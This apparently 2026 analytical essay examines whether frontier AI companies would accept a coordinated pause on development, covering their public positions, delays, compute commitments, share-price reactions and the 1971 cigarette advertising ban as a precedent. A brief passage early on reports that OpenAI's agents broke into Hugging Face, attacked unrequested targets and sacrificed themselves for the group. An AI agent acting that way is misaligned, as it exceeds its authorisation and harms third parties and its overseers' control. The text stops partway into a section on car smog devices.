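Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei backed a joint pause at Davos in January, but only in answer to a hypothetical question. Anthropic went further in June with *When AI builds itself*, a report on AI systems designing and training their own successors (recursive self-improvement). The company wrote that it was already delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic supported a pause, but only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier", in several countries, stopped under the same conditions.

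For a coordinated pause, companies would have to confirm that their rivals had stopped, agree on how fast was too fast, and give somebody the authority to call the pause. No mechanism for any of this existed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Anthropic pointed to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the call was genuine and thought Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

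The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July. By the time the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote about it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier companies had signed it. The signatories warned that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked only for the tools to pace development later, so signing committed nobody to a sacrifice. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies, though OpenAI expected the need for pacing to arise "at some point in the future".

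By September, Amodei thought the time for pacing had come, and he gave two reasons in his first essay on the subject. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by how OpenAI's agents had behaved when they broke into Hugging Face. They had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and had sacrificed themselves for the group's success.

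He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. In 2026, he thought, even an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
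2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to giving evaluators access regardless of what its rivals did. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that limits on speed required coordination across the industry, which would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is how a defensive investor would reason, though Anthropic would probably build AI anyway.

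The White House chose a milder approach. On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord's "four layers of controls and audits". Each company has to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and set up a committee of independent directors to oversee the whole process.

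None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The companies had already adopted several of the practices, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). They agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and accepted that turning the commitments into law later might make sense.

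On 30 November, two months after the accord, Amodei published a second essay, in which he asked Congress for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would make companies wait before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days but adopted only 14 at Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to commercial pressure. He called the 14-day wait an experiment and said it might get longer.

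The length of the wait could make a large difference. If a company finishes a new frontier model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would let its researchers use the newest model to develop the next one for 76 of those days. A 60-day wait would leave them 30 days, and with a 90-day wait they would always be working with the previous model.

### What each company said

Several days before Amodei's September essay, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would support international approaches to deciding when to slow or halt AI work, even if capabilities improved more slowly as a result (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Sam Altman later said that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". He accepted that safety measures had significant drawbacks but thought pacing was worth them. OpenAI also committed to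 embedded evaluators.

Hassabis, at Google DeepMind, thought the direction of Amodei's plan was correct but the details needed work. Earlier in the year he had proposed an industry-funded standards body that would test frontier models, modelled on the organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Hassabis doesn't set Alphabet's budget, however. Pichai signed the accord, but it doesn't address pace, so his signature doesn't show whether Alphabet would accept a slower one. Amazon and Microsoft were not among the accord's six signatories, but that isn't evidence that either objected to it.

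Musk reposted Amodei's essay with the comment "Dario is right". That summer he had suggested giving competitors a week or two to review each new model, since they have the expertise and an incentive to keep one another honest. This would use rivalry to solve part of the monitoring problem, but a company that feared its competitors might be reluctant to show them an unreleased model.

Zuckerberg disagreed with calls for coordination. He wrote that every lab had "the responsibility and incentive to move at the pace required" to train safely and could do so on its own, and that companies already faced "significant liability" if their models caused harm. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that he also wanted companies to use most of their computing power to serve people "rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement". He and Amodei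 were therefore worried about the same activity, but they disagreed about whether companies needed an agreement to restrain it.

The accord's opening principle, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", is close to Zuckerberg's view. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that Amodei afterwards stressed to reporters that the accord was only "a start". Duball quotes Zuckerberg using the same phrase.

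At Microsoft, Satya Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" and the idea of embedded evaluators. But he insisted that the effort "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities" and had to include other countries and academic researchers. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's own AI development, shared the goal of developing advanced AI safely but criticised Anthropic for treating Claude too much like a person.

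Microsoft's position had hardened by December. In *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), the company called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also wanted governments to set limits on autonomous AI research that would tighten as systems became more capable and independent. If those limits proved too weak, a government could restrict a developer's access to computing power. Meta's chief executive had argued for leaving such decisions to each lab, but Microsoft now wanted governments to have authority over some of them.

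Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed new laws and regulations outright. He thought market forces would lead each company to hold a product back until it was confident that customers would appreciate it. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that are racing and gains from their spending whoever wins, so it is an exception to the argument that a company is better off when everyone else stops.

Huang still signed the accord, alongside Amodei. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Nvidia also signed the Dumfries House Principles in December, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The principles are ten British-led commitments on responsible development. Signing a general declaration is therefore very weak evidence that a company wants a slowdown.

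### Who has given something up?

Sacrifices are better evidence than statements, and Anthropic has announced several. It postponed the pretraining of its next model, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, which delayed some launches. In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others were following, including several senior research leaders.

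Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would use up nearly half of that. Lotz (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the announcement also came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. New shareholders might have been expecting a faster schedule.

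Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gives up by pausing pretraining for six weeks. When *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) appeared on the LessWrong forum, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. That gives some reassurance, but employees might disagree about what counts as a pause when development never completely stops.

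Anthropic also benefits from the delay. It used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues and to protect its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. If thieves copied the weights, Anthropic would lose much of its lead at once. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm that is ahead can gain from slowing down briefly even if its rival never does. A six-week delay by a leading company fits that result, so it doesn't prove that the company would accept a longer or more expensive one.

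The delay also followed a period of unusually fast progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At twice its old pace, a company could pause for six of every 12 weeks and still advance as quickly as before.

Anthropic's clearest concession may be allowing METR to inspect it. Inspections make it harder to cheat on a later agreement, and Anthropic accepted them before any law required its competitors to do the same. METR's finding was also awkward for a company calling for a slower pace.

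OpenAI has made sacrifices too, but it had less choice. Its partial pause in the summer followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. On the day of the White House accord, Altman said OpenAI would postpone its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". A private company has more freedom to disappoint investors, but postponing the listing didn't deprive OpenAI of money to race with. According to Basu, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding, and it launched several products on the day of the accord to make AI more capable and independent.

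Meta declined to coordinate, but Zuckerberg said it had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe and secure. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he added. If his account is right, Meta accepted a delay without any promise from its rivals. But delaying a product isn't the same as slowing the training of the next model, and a company may have to delay an unreliable product in its own interest.

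Constantin reports that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in the Gemini models the day before Anthropic announced its delay. Hassabis was apparently benefiting from the process that Amodei wanted to slow. Musk launched xAI four months after signing the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so his support in 2026 needs to be backed by a firmer commitment.

None of this makes Hassabis or Musk a hypocrite. Both supported a joint slowdown, and the defensive company in the earlier games would never pause alone. A company that keeps going while its rivals do may still honour a joint slowdown, so whether it pauses alone is a poor test of whether it would honour a joint one.

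### Does the record count against the hypothesis?

Four facts about each developer help compare the possible explanations. The staff percentages come from a count that Mowshowitz quotes, made on the evening of 28 July using staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| | Did its leaders back coordinated pacing? | Does it have an older business to protect? | Had a leader warned of catastrophe by 2023? | Staff who signed the July letter |
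|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Yes | No | Yes | 9.8% |
| **OpenAI** | Yes | No | Yes | 3.3% |
| **Google DeepMind** | Yes | Yes, through Alphabet | Yes | 1.9% |
| **xAI** | Yes | No | Yes | Conspicuously few |
| **Microsoft** | Yes, with conditions | Yes | Yes | No figure |
| **Meta** | No | Yes | No | A substantial number |

All three developers that started without an older business backed coordination. Of the three that had an older business to protect, one backed it, one backed it with conditions and one rejected it. If defensive motives made companies more willing to slow down, we would expect the companies with older businesses to have been more supportive than the others.

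Belief in danger explains the responses better. Every company whose leaders had warned of catastrophe by 2023 supported pacing in 2026, at least with conditions, and the only company without such a warning declined. The warnings came first, so nobody could have chosen this explanation to fit the responses. It also agrees with the earlier games, in which a company that believes in AI will accept a binding pause once it sees enough danger. But leaders who had publicly warned about AI would look inconsistent if they opposed a slowdown, whatever they privately thought. Meta was also not united, since its chief scientist and director of alignment signed the July letter. They could sign without contradicting Zuckerberg, who rejected a coordinated slowdown, because the letter called only for the tools to make one possible.

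Fear of disaster can also keep a company in the race. A reader of StanislavKrym's post describes a developer that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds advanced AI first and a 60% chance if somebody else does. It would want everyone to slow down, but stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. Anthropic has behaved roughly this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's safety standards are still too low to justify the racing it encourages in others.

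A company's position in the race is a less convincing explanation. Anthropic was ahead when Amodei called for a slowdown, and a leader has an obvious interest in keeping its lead, while Meta was still trying to catch up. But Musk supported the plan from further behind, and Hassabis supported it even though Google had admitted to trailing in coding. Companies behind the leader might want a slowdown so that they can catch up, but if trailing can explain both support and opposition, it doesn't help much in explaining how companies responded.

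Companies' positions partly reflect their business models, and they seem to favour restraints that would do them little harm. Meta has billions of users, so a rule that most computing power should go towards serving people would suit it. Limits on autonomous AI research would most affect the labs that do the most of it. Microsoft earns its money from software and cloud services, so it would lose little by supporting such limits. This doesn't show that either company is insincere, but a proposal deserves more weight when the company making it would also lose by it.

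Pressure from employees is consistent with how three of the six companies responded. The share of staff who signed the letter was highest at Anthropic, which made the most detailed proposals, and lower at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But Musk supported a slowdown even though almost no xAI employees signed. Zuckerberg didn't support one, despite the many signatories at Meta. Amodei signed the letter himself, so it is hard to say that Anthropic's staff pushed him into supporting a slowdown.

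Recruitment may be a subtler form of pressure. When people choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates tell them this. If so, labs competing for the same researchers would come to sound alike on safety even if their leaders disagreed.

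Public relations could also have played a part. OpenAI had to repair its reputation after a hacking incident and a lawsuit, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Critics also suspect the leading labs of wanting rules that would hold back smaller competitors. These motives would explain why companies mostly offered statements of support rather than sacrifices, but not why Zuckerberg argued against a vague proposal he could have supported without giving anything up.

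Meta's ambitions matter most for the hypothesis. If Zuckerberg wants superintelligence for its own sake and sees little danger in it, Meta is the kind of conviction-driven company that would oppose even a binding pause, and its refusal would support the hypothesis. But the evidence about Meta's motives was mixed before September, and it would be circular to infer conviction from the refusal and then count the refusal as evidence for the hypothesis.

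Meta could also be a defensive company that doesn't trust its rivals. Such a company would keep investing unless it was fairly sure the others would stop, and nothing on offer in September could have made it sure. Amodei's plan had no binding limits yet and depended on governments that had not agreed to it. The hypothesis is about arrangements that reliably hold rivals back, and no company was offered one in 2026.

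Answers from six companies would prove little even if they were all clear. Only one of the six declined, so a random guess at which one would be right one time in six. The answers also weren't independent, because Musk, Hassabis and Zuckerberg all reacted to the same essay within days, and Altman, Musk and Amodei all have a history at OpenAI.

Most of the evidence against the hypothesis that defensive companies are more likely to back a slowdown comes from the three incumbents. Suppose someone began 2026 thinking it equally likely that a defensive company backs a slowdown 80% of the time or 50% of the time, the rate expected if defensive motives made no difference. If all three incumbents are defensive and Microsoft is counted as backing a slowdown, their responses raise the probability of the 80% theory from 50% to 51%. If Nadella's conditions mean Microsoft should be counted as not backing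 one, the probability falls to 20%. It would fall further if Hassabis's support didn't extend to Alphabet's board.

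## How do money already committed and rank in the race change the cost of a pause?

A company that joined the AI race because of its rivals may no longer be willing to leave on terms it would have accepted at the start. By 2026 the large developers had built data centres, signed leases and taken on debt, and they would have to keep paying for these during a pause. They also had positions in the race to protect or improve. Either the financial commitments or the position can change how a company responds to a slowdown proposal, even if its original motive has not changed.

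### After the money is spent

A company can't recover money it has already spent, so only the costs it can still avoid should affect its decision to continue. This can make a pause less attractive. Suppose the incumbent in the two-part test has already spent part of the 30 that a frontier model costs, and a pause would end the project for good. The next table shows what the incumbent would earn.

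| Already spent | Both pause | It builds alone | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 100 | 90 | 65 |
| **10** | 90 | 90 | 65 |
| **20** | 80 | 90 | 65 |
| **30** | 70 | 90 | 65 |

Once the incumbent has spent more than 10, finishing the model costs less than the 20 in new revenue the model would bring if rivals stopped. The incumbent would then break a voluntary pause, even though it began as a defensive investor. It would still accept a binding pause, but its gain from one falls from 35 to 5 as it spends the money.

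A developer partway through building a model would lose less from a temporary pause than from a permanent halt, because it could finish the model later. Each new model also needs new spending, which a pause would save. Past spending should therefore matter most for data centres and long contracts, which outlast several generations of models.

### Payments that continue during a pause

Anthropic disclosed unusually detailed figures because it was preparing to sell shares. Its filing of 2 November 2026 listed $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). About $121 billion was for Google's cloud. The total excluded another estimated $150–175 billion in computing payments (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3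 Revenue*, 2026).

Eight days later the total had reached $900.9 billion. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that $70.7 billion of it was due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at the same rate, so without growth its revenue would not quite cover the first year's payments. The company can't count on keeping that revenue either, because its customers can leave at any time, as *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) notes.

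Anthropic could still afford a short pause. Ninety days of those payments come to about $17 billion, and the company had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A pause of several years would be much harder to afford. If the $451.6 billion includes the first year's payments, the rest averages about $117 billion a year through 2030. Revenue would have to rise by roughly 70% from its third-quarter rate just to match that. Anthropic might achieve this by selling its existing models to more people, but it signed the contracts expecting to have better models to sell.

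Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's AI commitments, $213.8 billion, came with contractual conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), so they are less firm than the rest. One agreement, with xAI's owner SpaceX, costs Anthropic $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). That right would not help in a 90-day pause, because Anthropic would pay $3.75 billion during the notice period and then lose the capacity just when it needed to resume training. In a two-year pause, it would save Anthropic most of the cost.

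Short-term computing contracts are easier to drop but more expensive. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter and told investors that it cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. Part of that premium pays for the option to stop. A lab that signs long contracts to save money gives up that option, so a pause costs it more.

Debt spreads the cost of a pause to companies that don't train frontier models. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, describes a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company carries about $35 billion of debt, and the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. Broadcom could lose money if a long pause left Anthropic unable to pay, so it has a reason to oppose one.

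Lenders were already becoming more cautious in 2026. In February investors wanted to buy nearly five times as many bonds as were on offer, but by July they wanted less than twice as many, according to Masoni's Reuters analysis, *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned that disappointing returns could cause a sudden withdrawal of financing. A pause could bring such disappointing returns, but it could also reassure lenders because the companies would need to borrow less.

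Anthropic's directors have some legal freedom to accept lower profits, but the company must still pay its suppliers. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and has to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose.

### What 90 idle days cost

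A $50 billion data centre that lasts five years loses $10 billion in value a year if we spread the cost evenly (straight-line depreciation). A 90-day pause would therefore waste about $2.5 billion, or 5% of the original cost, if the whole building stood idle. Some of it would almost certainly stay in use, because a company can still run its existing models during a pause in training.

| During the 90 days | Value lost |
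|---|---|
| The whole data centre stands idle | $2.5 billion |
| The 40% that was training models stands idle, and the rest serves customers | $1 billion |
| That 40% also serves existing models, at three-quarters of its former value | $0.25 billion |

Five years is also too short a life for some of the assets. Google's recent split between servers and buildings was roughly 65% to 35%. With that split, and with servers lasting six years and buildings 25, leaving all of them idle would waste about $1.5 billion. But interest at 5% on the full $50 billion would add about $0.6 billion, and depreciation leaves out any profit the company would have made above its costs.

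The most important assumption is that somebody wants the spare capacity. In June 2026 Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence put demand for AI computing at five to ten times supply or more, according to Axios' *Tech stock slump could be a reality-check moment*. Caixin's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026) reports that the research firm Bernstein thought demand for AI chips came more from running models than from training them. If they are right, little of the capacity would stand idle. But prices would fall if every paused developer sold its capacity at once. Customers who want capacity at a low price may also be unwilling to pay what it was worth to its owner for training.

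The cloud companies are best placed to make this switch because they have customers waiting. Meta can use extra computing for its advertising. SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic at two sites and was training its own Grok 5 model at one of them. OpenAI and Anthropic can serve more customers with existing models, but their income depends on customers still wanting those models.

### How quickly a model loses its customers

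Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured how long demand for AI models lasts. They used weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing a line of text. The data cover 358 model versions from 41 AI developers. A version doesn't change after release, so it can't wear out as a machine does. If it loses revenue relative to the rest of the market, that is usually because a better model has appeared.

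The typical frontier version lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch phase and kept about 4% after a year. At the study's central rate, versions lose value roughly ten times as fast as the servers that run them, if those servers last the five to six years assumed in company accounts. The speed depends on what customers use the version for. A version's share of programming work halved in nine weeks, but its share of role-play took 29 weeks to halve and its share of translation didn't fall.

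A lab that paused alone would therefore lose customers quickly, especially if it sold mainly to programmers. Anthropic seems to agree. Mowshowitz interprets its filing as a claim that the company will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement.

A joint pause is very different from pausing alone, because most of the loss comes from competitors. Zhang and colleagues estimate that rivals' newer versions took about four-fifths of the share that an older version lost. The developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how willing buyers are to substitute one of the developer's models for another. Price cuts had almost no effect.

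Their model also gives a formula for what happens if every company with closed models stops improving them while models that anyone can download keep improving. Each company then loses customers only to the downloadable models. The annual rate of loss is θ × s₀ × g, where θ is how strongly buyers respond to capability, s₀ is the market share of the downloadable models and g is how fast they improve. The study puts θ at 2.74. If s₀ were 20% and g were 1, the rate would be 0.55, so a closed model would lose about 13% of its share in 90 days, compared with about half if its rivals kept releasing models.

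The loss in a short pause would probably be larger than 13%. Buyers switch slowly, taking about five and a half weeks to close half the gap to their eventual choice. For the first few weeks of a pause, older models would keep losing customers to newer ones released just before it. The rare four-week periods with no comparable rival release support this, because the versions on sale lost almost as much share as they usually did after such a release. OpenRouter's customers find it unusually easy to leave, and the data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use the labs' own apps.

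Under its assumptions about how fast investment grows, the study estimates that 76% to 86% of what developers spend on model versions in a year replaces capability that competitors have made obsolete. This gives some idea of how much a joint pause could save. Some of the spending must be defensive, but even a company with no rivals would eventually want to replace its models.

Part of that saving would come at customers' expense. After adjusting for quality, the price of using AI fell by 71% a year, almost entirely because of new models. In ninety days without new models, customers would miss a price drop of about 26%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI companies invest too little, because buyers gain more from a better model than rivals lose. But their analysis leaves out the dangers of AI, which are the main reason to pause.

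### Leaders and followers

A leader has more to gain from a freeze than a follower, and the OpenRouter estimates give a rough idea of how much. In those estimates, raising a model's capability by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely models differ, multiplies its market share by about 15.

Suppose two companies share a market and the leader is half a standard deviation ahead. If their prices are equal and customers switch immediately, the leader has 80% of the market and the follower 20%. The study finds that after a release puts a developer ahead, its lead shrinks by about 40–50% a year. The table uses the middle of that range when both companies keep racing. When only the leader pauses, the table has the follower improving by one standard deviation a year, close to the average rate in the data.

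| | Leader's share after 90 days | Leader's share after a year |
|---|---|---|
| **Both race** | 77% | 68% |
| **Both pause** | 80% | 80% |
| **Only the leader pauses** | 67% | 20% |

The follower loses only three percentage points of the market in a joint pause of 90 days, which it might give up to save the cost of a new model. It loses 12 points in a joint pause of a year. So a follower could accept a short pause and reject a long one, even if it was spending defensively.

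The follower would much prefer a rule that restrained only the leader. A fixed ceiling on capability does this for a while, because companies below the ceiling can keep building until they reach it and erase the leader's lead. A waiting period before a company can use its newest model for research also restrains the company with the best model the most. A leader that accepts one of these rules gives up more than a leader that proposes a freeze.

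These figures are averages, and a real follower may be about to overtake the leader. A company that has just released its best model would want a freeze to begin immediately, while a rival with a stronger model nearly finished would want to wait a few months. Which company is ahead can also be debatable. People often described Anthropic as the leader when Amodei wrote his September essay, but Mowshowitz thinks its models did poorly that quarter compared with OpenAI's. A company that is losing its lead has the strongest interest in a freeze, though it might prefer to keep racing if it expects to recover soon.

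Financial commitments can also matter more than rank. A leader that has promised hundreds of billions of dollars in payments may need revenue from its next model more than it needs to keep its lead, while a follower with a profitable older business can wait.

### What share prices showed

Some investors expected the hyperscalers to gain from slower spending before the September essay. In July, Masoni reported that some fund managers were selling shares in chip makers and buying shares in their cloud customers. One of them, Alexis Bossard, thought an end to rising capex would "definitely be a relief for hyperscalers". The bank UBS expected capex growth to slow from 76% in 2026 to 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028. Its 2026 capex forecast of $673 billion soon proved too low.

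Amodei published his essay on a Saturday, and markets reacted on Monday 14 September. In morning trading Alphabet rose almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while Amazon fell about 1.6% (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*). Among chip makers, Nvidia closed down 3.4%, Broadcom 4.8% and Marvell 7.3%, and an index of semiconductor companies lost 5.9% (정, 2026, *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향*). The sector that includes Alphabet and Meta closed up 2.8%, while the S&P 500 fell 0.5% (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings*).

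Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, gave Roytburg an explanation that fits this pattern. He said that if AI progress slowed, the cloud companies could stop building and "just digest what they have". Their revenue could keep growing while their spending fell. He compared this to Amazon after the pandemic, when it built fewer warehouses and its cash flow surged.

Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up. Meta's shares should rise under either theory, but under Luria's, every developer builds less, while under Ives's, the followers keep building. The fall in chip shares fits Luria's theory better, since followers who kept building would still need chips.

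Other news also moved prices that day. Oil was rising, the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5%, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. *血流成河！芯片产业链蒸发超5000亿美元，特朗普大怒，AI“刹车”风暴如何演绎* (樊, 2026) reports that SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell 11%. But OpenAI had just postponed its stock market listing, which would have hurt SoftBank even without talk of a slowdown. Oil and interest rates can't easily explain why Alphabet rose while Nvidia fell, so the difference between the two is better evidence than either move alone.

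The size of the moves doesn't show how much a slowdown would be worth. A 2% rise could mean that investors raised their estimate of the chance of a slowdown by 10 percentage points and expected one to add 20% to the company's value, or that they raised it by 40 points and expected a slowdown to add only 5%. Luria himself doubted that the labs were really slowing down, because none had announced a halt to training. Deutsche Bank, which 樊 quotes, found it hard to imagine companies stepping back while their rivals kept investing.

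The gains also don't prove that the cloud companies were spending defensively. Investors may simply think that these companies spend too much, whatever their rivals do. Meta's plan to spend more had worried its investors in 2025, when no slowdown was expected. To separate the two explanations, we would need to compare how a company's shares react when it cuts spending alone and when its rivals cut too. The September prices also leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies at the centre of the proposal, because neither had publicly traded shares.

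A company might reject a pause even if its shareholders would clearly gain from one. Meta's shares rose on news of a possible slowdown, but Zuckerberg, who controls the company, rejected a coordinated one.

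## Have rivals ended a costly race together before, and was it collusion?

Investors who bought Alphabet and Meta shares in September seemed to think that the big AI companies would earn more if they all slowed down. Companies in other industries have tried holding back together. American cigarette makers legally got what they wanted in 1971, when a law they had helped bring about took their advertisements off television. Carmakers on two continents agreed privately to hold back cleaner engines and ended up in antitrust cases.

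### Cigarettes leave television

Six companies sold nearly all the cigarettes in the United States in 1970. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), they spent about $361 million on advertising and promotion that year, including roughly $217 million on television and radio.

In July 1969 Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee that the whole industry was willing to stop broadcast advertising by September 1970. The companies first wanted Congress to exempt them from antitrust law, because a private agreement to stop might have been illegal. Congress banned the adverts instead. President Nixon signed the ban in April 1970, and it took effect on 2 January 1971, late enough for adverts to run during some big televised events, according to EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban*. Philip Morris spent $1.25 million on its last adverts on New Year's Day, according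 to Reason's *Cowboys, Camels, and Kids*.

Cullman's offer sounds like a defensive spender welcoming a rule that binds everyone, but the companies had other motives too. From 1968 to 1970, broadcasters had to air one anti-smoking advert for every four cigarette adverts, according to *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking*. Most of the anti-smoking adverts disappeared along with the cigarette adverts. Cigarettes smoked per adult fell by about 7% between 1966 and 1970, then rose by about 4% over the next three years. A 1979 Cato Institute article called the ban one of the "neater examples of industry's using regulation for its own purposes". The companies also knew that federal regulators had proposed their own broadcast ban, so they might have lost the adverts anyway.

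Voluntary restraint had already failed by then. In 1964 the companies adopted a joint advertising code with fines of up to $100,000. Lorillard, one of the smaller companies, left the code two years later to advertise how little tar its cigarettes contained.

### What the ban saved

Spending fell by 30% in 1971, to about $252 million. The companies therefore saved about half of their broadcasting money and put the other half into magazines, billboards, sponsorship and the like. R.J. Reynolds, for example, began sponsoring NASCAR's top stock-car series that year.

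The saving didn't last. *The impact of advertising regulation on industry* finds that advertising spending passed its old level within five years. The FTC's total for 1975 was $491 million, though after inflation that was about the same as in 1970. In the study's model of competing advertisers, 74% of the increase after the ban came from industry dynamics and 26% from learning, presumably about how to use the remaining media.

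Gallet (1999), *The effect of the 1971 advertising ban on behavior*, found that advertising had no significant effect on total demand for cigarettes before or after the ban, but that it made the companies compete harder before the ban. If so, the companies were mostly paying to take each other's customers, and as a group they had little to lose by stopping. We still can't tell whether each company was defensive, since a defensive company might have moved into magazines because its rivals were moving there, and an opportunistic one would have moved there anyway. Lorillard's exit from the code suggests that at least one company was opportunistic.

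Studies broadly agree that the ban softened competition, but its effect on profits is less clear. The economist Woodrow Eckard concluded in 1991 that competition had weakened and profit margins had risen, and an earlier study of share prices found that the companies' shareholders gained. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) found that smokers became more likely to stay with their usual brand, which helps established companies, but also that demand became more sensitive to price, which should have pushed margins down.

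The companies' ranking still changed after the ban. Philip Morris's share of the market rose from about 17% in 1970 to 31% in 1980, mainly because of Marlboro. No major company entered the market in the 1970s, but none had entered in the 1960s either, so the ban's effect on entry is hard to measure.

I take this to mean that AI companies would accept a rule that binds all of them, at least when the alternative looks worse. I also expect they would compete wherever the rule doesn't apply, and get better at it the longer the rule lasts. If AI developers responded to a limit on training as the cigarette companies responded to the ban, they would save about half of the spending it covered in the first year and almost none by the fifth.

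An earlier episode is more worrying. Before regulators stopped them, cigarette companies attacked each other's products with blunt claims about health. According to another Cato Institute article, these claims were an important weapon for smaller firms and sometimes did great damage to the whole industry, but the competition also led to rapid improvements in cigarette design. Later research found that low-tar cigarettes were little or no safer, so the improvements may have been worth less than they seemed. AI companies also compete over safety, and a pact that discouraged them from pointing out each other's failures would suit all of them but leave the public less informed.

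### Smog devices in California

By the early 1950s scientists had traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to cars. A device that cleaned a car's exhaust made the car more expensive but no nicer to drive, and it barely improved the air its owner breathed, because most of the fumes came from other cars. No carmaker could expect to sell many more cars by fitting one. But each had to worry that a rival would fit one, because regulators might then require every carmaker to do so.

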